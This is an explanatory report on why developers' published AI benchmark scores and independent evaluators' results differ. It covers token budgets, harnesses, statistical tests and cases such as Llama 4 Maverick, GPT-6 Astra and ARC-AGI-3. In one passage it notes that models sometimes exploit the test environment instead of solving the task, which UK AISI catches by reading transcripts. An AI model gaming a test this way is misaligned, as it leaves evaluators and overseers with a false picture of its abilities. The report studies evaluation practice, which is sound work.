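# Resolving discrepancies between developer-reported and independently measured AI capabilities

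## What a capability result is, and how two results can disagree

A capability result is a measurement of what an AI model can do. Most are scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, such as solving 60 of 100 programming tasks. Some are conclusions based on several scores, such as that a model could not give an amateur serious help with a chemical weapon. The company that built the model nearly always publishes first. Government institutes, non-profits and benchmark owners then test the same model and sometimes get a different result. Working out why the results differ and which to believe is a new practice with few standard methods, and most well-documented cases come from 2025 and 2026.

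### Who publishes, and who checks

A developer publishes its numbers in two places. The launch post is the blog article or press release that announces a model and gives the headline scores. The system card is a longer document in which the developer reports its capability and safety tests at release.

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) argues that press releases and company blogs now largely define the state of the art, as peer-reviewed papers once did. The paper covers 139 model releases by eleven developers in 2025, which used 231 different benchmarks. Of these benchmarks, 38.5% appeared in only one release, and 63.2% were used by only one developer, which left no competitor's advertised score to compare. The count leaves out system cards, so it shows what companies chose to promote and probably understates what they tested.

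Few organizations independently check developers' capability results. The main government one in the United States is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the standards agency NIST. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. A spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that its 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue. CAISI had recently been renamed CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, when FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) appeared in late October. The evaluations most relevant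 here were published under the old name.

Britain's counterpart to CAISI is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In December 2025 it said it had tested more than 30 advanced models. The publications listed in its *Updates on AISI's work* include spring 2026 cyber evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its collaborations with developers are voluntary, like CAISI's.

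Among the groups outside government, METR is a US non-profit that measures how much work models can do on their own and reviews developers' risk reports. Epoch AI is a research group that runs benchmarks and publishes the scores. ARC Prize is a non-profit that owns the ARC-AGI family of puzzle tests, and Artificial Analysis is a company that runs commercial models on a common set of tests and ranks them.

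These bodies differ most in the access they get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed current practice and found that most outside evaluators get only the public programming interface that ordinary customers use. A few get early or privileged access. Government institutes have gone furthest. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards (the refusals and filters that stop a released model from answering some requests), and some government collaborations have extended to internal documents and the model's written-out reasoning. METR has also gone beyond public testing, and *Frontier AI Auditing* counts METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at even the lowest of the paper's four grades. The terms of privileged access are usually in confidential contracts, and the developer can influence the timing,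 the scope and what the evaluator may publish.

An evaluator with customer access can often tell that its score differs from the developer's but not why.

### A score belongs to a whole setup

A capability score depends on the model and everything around it during the test, although people write "the model scores 60%" as if the number were a property of the model alone. Eight parts of this combination largely determine the score.

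| Part of the setup | What it covers | How it can move the score |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model under test: an early snapshot, the released model or a later update | Developers go on changing a model after they first test it |
| Harness | The software around the model, which sets its memory between steps and manages its context | A better harness lets the same model finish longer tasks |
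| Reasoning effort | How much the model may think before it answers | Higher settings usually score higher and cost more |
| Token budget | How much text the model may use on each task, in tokens (word fragments) | A small budget cuts off the longest tasks first |
| Tools | Web search, a code interpreter and the like | Some questions become easy with the right tool |
| Question set | Which questions, how many, and whether they are public | A model may have trained on public questions |
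| Scoring rule | What counts as a pass, and how many attempts the model gets | The best of five attempts beats a single attempt |
| Safeguards | Refusals and filters that stay on during the test | A refusal usually scores as a wrong answer |

Suppose a developer tests a model, M, on 100 programming tasks with a limit of ten million tokens per task, and reports that M solved 60. A government institute runs the same version of M on the same tasks, with the same harness and scoring rule, but limits each attempt to one million tokens, and M solves 48. The results differ because 12 of the tasks take M between one and ten million tokens to solve. Both results are correct, but neither means much without its token budget.

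The invented gap is plausible. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports tests of models across a range of token budgets rather than at one fixed budget. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on two public software benchmarks by about 25%. In the institute's own suite of short cybersecurity tasks, models solved around 8% of the tasks only once the budget reached ten million tokens. On one long simulated attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with less than 30 million tokens.

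A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes with 80% probability. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million, so someone who read only the first number would greatly underestimate what the model can do.

UK AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra budget than older ones do. If an evaluator holds the budget constant to keep scores comparable from year to year, each new generation will therefore score further below its developer's figure, even if everyone reports honestly. Budget does not explain every gap, though. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score leveled off within its usual budget. Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written.

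Reproducing another party's setup exactly is hard. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, says a replication may need a near-identical model version, the exact prompts and the scoring rubrics, and acknowledges that these are often difficult to obtain. The report adds that small changes in wording can shift results, as can the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Some of that randomness remains even when two teams match every setting they know about, so a rerun rarely gives exactly the same number.

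### Three ways for two results to disagree

The simplest disagreement is a shortfall, where the independent result is lower than the developer's. If the developer's result was too high, buyers pay for ability they won't get and policymakers overestimate the model, which matters a good deal when they want to know how far behind a rival country's model is. But a shortfall alone is weak evidence that the developer inflated its result. An evaluator with customer access, a plain harness and a modest budget will tend to get a lower result than a developer who has spent months tuning the software around its own model. The developer's figure may even be the better guide to what an expert customer could achieve.

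In an excess, the independent result is higher than the developer's. This is welcome on an ordinary benchmark, but for a dangerous ability it is the worst of the three, because developers' safety frameworks typically call for extra protections only once a model crosses a capability threshold. If the developer's testers put too little effort into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training, they may place the model below a threshold it has in fact passed. Commercial pressure adds to the problem, because a high score on a bioweapons test delays the product, whereas a high score on a coding test helps sell it. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead.

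A score can also be too high because models sometimes exploit the test environment instead of solving the task. An evaluator who misses this will overstate the model's ability. To catch it, UK AISI has staff read the transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations.

In the third kind of disagreement, both sides accept the data but disagree about what they show. For example, a developer reports that its model did poorly on questions about pathogens and concludes that it could not help anyone build a biological weapon. A reviewer accepts the score but objects that the questions tested general microbiology rather than the steps that would actually hold a weapon-builder back. Rerunning the test would not settle this, because the dispute is about the inference. The Frontier Model Forum lists some of the reasoning errors reviewers look for in such cases, including treating an absence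 of evidence as evidence of absence and underestimating attackers. The risk is that the developer reaches a safety conclusion the evidence does not support, and it may already have based a release on that conclusion. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best-known examples of this kind of scrutiny.

In practice, these kinds of disagreement overlap. Once both sides see that a shortfall comes from the token budget, they no longer dispute the numbers but still disagree about which budget better represents how the model is used.

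### Why governments lean on developers' figures

Baack and colleagues counted 139 releases from eleven developers in 2025. By May 2026, CAISI had done a little over 40 evaluations in its whole existence, and UK AISI had evaluated a little over 30 models by the end of 2025. Many of the 139 releases were minor variants that no security agency would care about, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. Still, no government agency is going to retest every release, let alone the many claims made about each one.

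Government testing is also limited in scope. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the center toward demonstrable national security risks, such as cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and toward the state of international competition. A ministry that wants to know whether a model is good at benefits paperwork will mostly find the developer's own figures. Money and staff also limit testing. Brundage and colleagues note that most governments persistently struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts, and UK AISI's findings on budgets imply that a trustworthy test of a new model costs far more than a quick one. Developers also update models after release, often without giving outside evaluators access for a fresh assessment, so even a good government result becomes outdated.

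Governments have started to build tests that developers cannot prepare for. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models, published a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions with CAISI in October 2026. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company had held out the data because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they do better on those questions than on the subject in general. NIST also has a program called AITE, in which data owners submit datasets that are not public and developers submit models. Defense One (2026) reported in July that the first evaluations were due to begin in August.

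Outsiders can use an independent result only if someone publishes it, and publication has become uncertain in the United States. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, from unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented a new executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised the matter with two senior officials. Publication did not stop entirely, as CAISI and UK AISI released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July.

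The executive order sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and asks participating developers for up to 30 days of early access to qualifying models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outside party in a position to catch errors. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August and had still not released it a month later. The administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. If a classified test contradicts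 a developer's claim, other governments and the public may have only the claim to rely on.

### No agreed procedure

AI developers and outside evaluators have no agreed rules for what happens when their results differ, while other fields have rules for when an inspector's reading differs from the manufacturer's. The Frontier Model Forum said in August 2025 that prescribed standards for third-party assessment did not exist, and Brundage and colleagues described the standards as of the end of that year as nascent but quickly evolving. Official guidance is coming out piece by piece. For example, NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift, the help a model gives a person beyond what they could already do.

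The existing methods are those evaluators have used in particular cases, plus several proposals for filling the gaps. Arranged in a sensible order, they make seven steps.

1. Check that the difference is larger than chance would produce.
2. Find the cause by comparing the two setups part by part, the step at the center of the case over ARC-AGI-3, a test that ARC Prize built from interactive games.
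3. Ask whether cheating or safeguards spoiled the measurement.
4. Test the claim on benchmarks the developer did not choose, as CAISI did in April 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.
5. Decide which side has to prove what.
6. Escalate if the two sides still cannot agree.
7. Publish the result, including any qualification it puts on the developer's claim.

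## Checking whether the difference is larger than chance

Even a faithful rerun of an evaluation can give a different score. An evaluator who finds a gap between developer-reported and independent results therefore needs to know how large a gap chance alone could produce before looking for another cause.

### The standard error of a score

Luck affects a score in two ways. A benchmark's questions are a sample of the many that someone could have written on the subject, and another sample would have suited the model slightly better or worse. The model's answers also vary, so it can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapted the usual way of measuring this from other sciences. The standard error is the typical distance between a score and the model's true average. If the model answers each question once, and every answer is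 simply right or wrong, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. About 95% of the time, the true average lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score.

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs get 65% of them right, and skilled non-experts get 34% even with web access. A model that scores 85% in a single run has a standard error of 2.5 points, so its true average could plausibly be between 80% and 90%. Halving that error would take four times as many questions.

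Rerunning the test only partly reduces uncertainty, because it averages out the variation in the model's answers but not the luck in which questions the benchmark contains. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both on 99 programming problems, running 16 models five times with each of two prompts. Even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the uncertainty by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. The pattern looks similar on a second benchmark, GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI runs most models on it 16 times, and its standard errors are still two to three points.

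### Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI took the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared its own GPQA Diamond score with the developer's. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

| Model | Reported | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error | Gap | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
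| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

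The last two columns come from a one-sample z-test. Epoch treats its own score as the model's true average and its standard error as the spread of other scores around that average. The z value is the gap between the two scores divided by the standard error. OpenAI reported 85.7 for GPT-5 and Epoch measured 84.5 with a standard error of 2.2, so z is 1.2 / 2.2, or 0.55. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large, in either direction, if there is no real difference. For GPT-5 it is 0.59, so chance alone would produce such a gap more than half the time.

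By convention, a result is statistically significant when p is below 0.05. For GPT-5, that would take a gap of 4.3 points (1.96 × 2.2). None of the eight models' gaps came close to significance. Epoch concluded that most developers' scores are close to its own and that systematic overestimation is rare, but cautioned that it had tested only one model per developer on one benchmark.

An earlier gap was too large to be explained by chance. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of three points. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in test settings but could not say which ones, because people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt and temperature they used.

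### The developer's own error

Epoch's z-test accounts for the error in Epoch's score but not in the developer's. The developer's figure is also a score on 198 questions, and if it comes from a single run, its standard error is about 2.5 points. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which for GPT-5 gives √(2.2² + 2.5²), or 3.3 points. The gap would then have to reach about 6.5 points, not 4.3, to be significant, and the test would usually miss a five-point overstatement by the developer.

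Excluding Mistral, whose figure was not its own, six of the seven self-reported scores in the table are higher than Epoch's, and the average gap over all seven is 1.1 points. If each gap were equally likely to go either way, the developer's score would be higher in six or more of the seven about one time in 16. Uncertainty in Epoch's scores alone gives the average a standard error of about one point, so the seven gaps are about as consistent with developers generally reporting scores two points too high as with no exaggeration at all.

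### Comparing question by question

The 6.5-point threshold assumes that OpenAI's and Epoch's errors are unrelated, but both used the same 198 questions. If the questions happen to suit GPT-5, they raise both scores, and that part of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller therefore recommends pairing the two results on each question and computing the standard error of their differences.

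Pairing needs both sides' results for every question, but the published numbers allow a rough estimate of how much it would help. The standard error is 2.6 points for a single run at 84.5% and 2.2 for Epoch's average. If that average comes from the usual 16 runs, variation in GPT-5's answers contributes only about 1.4 points of error to a single run, and the choice of questions contributes the rest. When both sides use the same questions, only the variation in answers matters, so a gap of about three points would be significant. GPT-5's 1.2-point gap is well below that too.

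The right threshold depends on what the two sides disagree about. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. When a developer and an evaluator dispute a score on the same benchmark, they usually disagree about accuracy on the fixed set, for which the ordinary standard error overstates the uncertainty.

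GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so chance can shift a score by several points. For *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on the benchmark with several prompts and temperatures and got averages from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of an identical setup varied by about as much.

### Showing that two results are equal

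A small test is so imprecise that it will find no significant difference between almost any two results. A non-significant difference therefore does not show that the results are the same, though it is often read that way. In Miller's example, which compares two models on 198 questions under reasonable assumptions, a test with one run each could reliably detect only gaps of at least 13.2 points. Ten runs each would lower that to 7.5 points, and detecting a three-point gap takes about 1,000 questions.

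Equivalence testing reverses the default assumption of no difference. The tester first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then assumes that the true difference is at least that large until there is enough evidence to reject that. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap falls entirely inside the margin. With Epoch's standard error, the interval for GPT-5 runs from −2.4 to +4.8 points, which is enough to call the two scores equivalent within five points but not within two.

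*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) calculates how many questions are needed to support a claim that a compressed model is equivalent to its original. Showing equivalence within two points on GPQA typically takes 749 questions if the models' answers are paired by question and 7,233 if they aren't. GPQA Diamond has only 198. Two runs of one model may disagree more or less often than a compressed model and its original, so these numbers are only a rough guide here, but one run on each side is clearly too little to confirm a developer's score to within two points.

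Singh also found that models with similar total scores can disagree on many individual questions. Two compressed versions of one model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 math problems, yet on nearly 18% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong. None of the 16 equivalence claims that Singh audited came with a numerical margin declared in advance or the question-by-question results a reader would need to check the claim.

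The choice of margin can decide the outcome. On *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, four models had significantly different scores in the two languages, but the scores counted as equivalent because the gaps were at most 4.8 points and the margin was ten. Few people arguing over a launch score would accept a margin that wide. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of three points for ratings of machine translations on a 100-point scale.

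*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends several runs per question, published uncertainty and an early check against the developer's scores. It was issued by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes Britain and the United States. It advises evaluators to then investigate "substantial discrepancies" but gives no number for "substantial". A developer and an evaluator who expect to disagree would do well to agree on a margin before either sees the results.

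### Reporting the best of several runs

All these calculations assume that the published score is an ordinary run or an average. If a developer instead runs the test five times and publishes the highest score, a standard error of 2.2 points means that score is expected to be about 2.6 points above the true average, even if every run is honest. This is an upper estimate for reruns on a fixed set of questions. If only the model's answers vary, by the 1.4 points estimated above for GPT-5, the expected inflation is about 1.6 points. Either amount would be enough to explain the average gap of 1.1 points in Epoch's table, but so would chance.

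Reporting the best of several attempts inflates a system's score, and the inflation grows with the number of attempts. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated two systems with the same true ability but different numbers of attempts. Reporting the best result raised a system's score by 1.5 points after three attempts and by 4.0 after fifty, so the system with more attempts appeared better. A leaderboard's top score is inflated in the same way, because the leader ranks first partly through luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tests a correction that reduces the inflation but still can't reliably rank models that are nearly tied.

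Developers can inflate scores this way without meaning to. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, and finds that most published scores are higher than the same model's median score across a range of plausible prompts. A developer who reports the score from the prompt that worked best during development will produce this pattern.

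The standard way to avoid inflating a score is to choose the prompt and settings on one set of questions and report the score on another. The International Network calls neglecting this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score. On GPQA Diamond that would leave 40 to 60 questions, and at 50 questions the standard error for a model that scores 85% is about five percentage points. On a small benchmark, a score measured this way is therefore too imprecise to settle most disputes.

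### The figures OpenAI changed after launching GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, withdrew it, and reposted it the same afternoon with different numbers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, traced the changes through archived copies of the page. The last column below comes from a later version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor, and the Claude models are Anthropic's.

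| Figure | First version | Changed to | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent-flaws version of ExploitBench (hacking) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
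| Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that an embargoed draft sent to journalists before launch had also given Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, that the live page changed this to 99.9%, and that ARC Prize measured only 62.7% with its own harness.

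An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, harness and run, and that the company had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance available to users. But Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that doing so is "better for their marketing". OpenAI describes its scores on its page as "the maximum at any effort", so each is the best result across several reasoning settings. This did not visibly inflate the score on GPQA Diamond, where OpenAI reported 96.0% and Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% and 96.1% at two settings, but the model got only about eight questions wrong, so there was little room for inflation.

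The FrontierMath scores fit a test of 41 questions, on which 40 correct answers make 97.6% (Astra's score throughout), 36 make 87.8% and 32 make 78%. If the test was that size, the revision doubled Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 from four questions to eight. Chance can easily produce a lead of four questions out of 41, but a lead of eight is statistically significant. So for a few hours the page showed a clear win for Astra, while the first and later versions showed only a probable one.

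Chance is a less likely explanation for the hallucination figures. Reuel and Hardy pointed out that Astra's system card doesn't give the number of test items. A drop from 4.2% to 2% could be chance with fewer than about 500 items, but not with many more. However, Astra's and Sol's rates fell together and then returned to exactly their original values, which looks more like a switch between two versions of the test or its grading than two lucky runs.

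The changes did not all favor Astra. Both Claude models gained on HealthBench Professional, and Sol's higher ExploitBench score narrowed Astra's lead over it. The archived copies show that several numbers changed within hours without a public explanation, but they don't establish that OpenAI selected flattering reruns. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that such late changes are not unusual, but that a company revising a score should report what changed about the test. When asked about Sol's ExploitBench score, OpenAI said the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy.

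## Finding the cause of a difference

When a gap is too large to blame on chance, the evaluator has to find out which part of the setup caused it. The surest method is to change one part at a time and rerun the test. But one run of a strong model on a hard benchmark can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the order of the checks matters. Evaluators have no standard order, but the one below starts with differences that would make every later comparison pointless and ends with the cause that is hardest to prove.

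| Order | Check | What the evaluator needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model version | The exact identifier of the tested model, whether customers can use it and, for downloadable models, a checksum (a digital fingerprint of the files) |
| 2 | Harness | The harness code, or at least a description of what the model can remember between steps |
| 3 | Reasoning effort and budget | The effort setting, the token limit per task, the number of attempts and the total cost |
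| 4 | Tools | A list of everything the model could call, including web search |
| 5 | Question set | The benchmark's version number and the identifiers of the questions |
| 6 | Scoring code | The code and the model's raw answers |
| 7 | Training on the test questions | What the developer searched its training data for, and what it removed |

Most of this would fit on one page. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a handbook on running models that think before they answer, asks anyone who reports a score to state much of it, but evaluators often have to ask for it or guess. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) audited 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models and found that none reported the number of failed runs next to the headline score. They want researchers to publish the full record of every run, along with the rule used to turn the records into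 a score. An outsider could then recompute the score without paying to run the model again.

If the developer shares the raw answers, the evaluator should check the scoring code first, because rescoring the answers takes little time. Cheating by the model and refusals by its safeguards can also cause a difference in scores, but matching the evaluation settings won't reveal either.

### The version of the model

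In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. Meta's launch announcement, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, credited an "experimental chat version" with a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. This was not the version people could download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which Meta's entry gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the entry to appeal to voters. The ordinary version later ranked around 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

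Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name, and LMArena did not specifically forbid customized versions. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta did not mention that the result didn't apply to the free model.

Rumors also spread that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reported that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, called them "simply not true". In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The two statements are compatible because Al-Dahle denied training on the test questions, while LeCun described choosing a model version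 to suit each test. In Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond, the released Maverick did about as well as Meta had reported.

Versions can also differ without any attempt to make the model look better, because developers show models before finishing them. OpenAI previewed its o3 model in December 2024, and the version it released in April 2025 did significantly worse than the preview on ARC Prize's puzzles, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

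Many companies host copies of downloadable models, and a model's score can depend on the host. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, kept everything else constant, and found that each model's score varied by host. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and some allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. The developer's own hosted copy is the natural reference, but evaluators may not trust the developer with private questions.

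### The harness: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the goal and the rules itself. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize tests every company's model with the same minimal harness to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the engineers who build software around it. An experiment with Duke University supports this choice. With a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

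In May 2026, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* attributes the failures to the models' reasoning, such as understanding the effect of a single move but misunderstanding the whole game because of it.

GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8% on the official leaderboard. The score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) traced part of the problem to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once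 the history passed 175,000 characters, so in long games Sol could no longer see its early moves.

OpenAI reran the test with two settings it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier thinking in the conversation, and compaction summarizes the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. With both settings on, Sol scored 38.3% on the 25 public games, compared with 13.3% with the official harness, and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

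OpenAI's diagnosis is convincing, even though the company had an obvious interest in it. The model and the games stayed the same, the lost memory explains why Sol spent so long on each move, and anyone can inspect ARC Prize's harness code. However, OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two settings. The 38.3% is also not a corrected official score, because the leaderboard uses a semi-private set of games. Sol did worse on those than on the public games with the same harness (7.8% against 13.3%). ARC Prize's testing policy predicts the reverse, because the public games are harder, although it counts gaps of up to 15 points as good agreement. The 38.3% does not show that Sol had overtaken Claude Opus 5 either, since Opus 5's 30.2% came from the official harness.

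ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's argument. In comments reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He allowed general-purpose settings that any customer can use and that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but considered it acceptable as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

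### Why ARC Prize publishes two scores

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at every level of reasoning effort.

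| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (approximate) | Provider Adapter cost (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

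The Standard harness compares models from different companies using the same minimal interface. It gives the model all the information it needs to solve each game, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under these conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it, which is closer to what a customer can achieve. ARC Prize decided to report both results from then on and label each with its harness.

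After the launch, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The technology news site TNW did so too, as its article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, so the 92-point difference combines the effects of changing the model and changing the harness. With the Standard harness for both, Sol scores 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. The nearest figure for Sol with retained reasoning and compaction is OpenAI's 38.3%, but that comes from the public games.

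Reasoning effort made a large difference to scores with the Standard harness but almost none with the Provider Adapter, where Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none". Scores this close to the ceiling can't be used to tell the effort settings apart, especially because ARC Prize runs each test only once. OpenAI's embargoed draft reported 98.6%, the same as ARC Prize's score at maximum effort. OpenAI later revised its figure upward.

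Neither harness is equally fair to all models. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that hides it probably lowers their scores more than those of models that rely on written notes. The Provider Adapter removes this handicap, but its score then partly measures the quality of the company's memory software. The Provider Adapter score is probably more useful to a buyer choosing a model for long tasks, and the Standard score to someone tracking how models compare across companies.

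### How much a harness usually matters

Changing the harness often has a much smaller effect. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's default harnesses with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Neither product enabled Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 to complete longer tasks than METR's harnesses did. Vats and Golev's *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) held the model fixed and found that pass rates differed by at most eight percentage points between harnesses. However, the number of tokens needed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, so under a tight budget an inefficient harness could lower the pass rate by much more than eight points.

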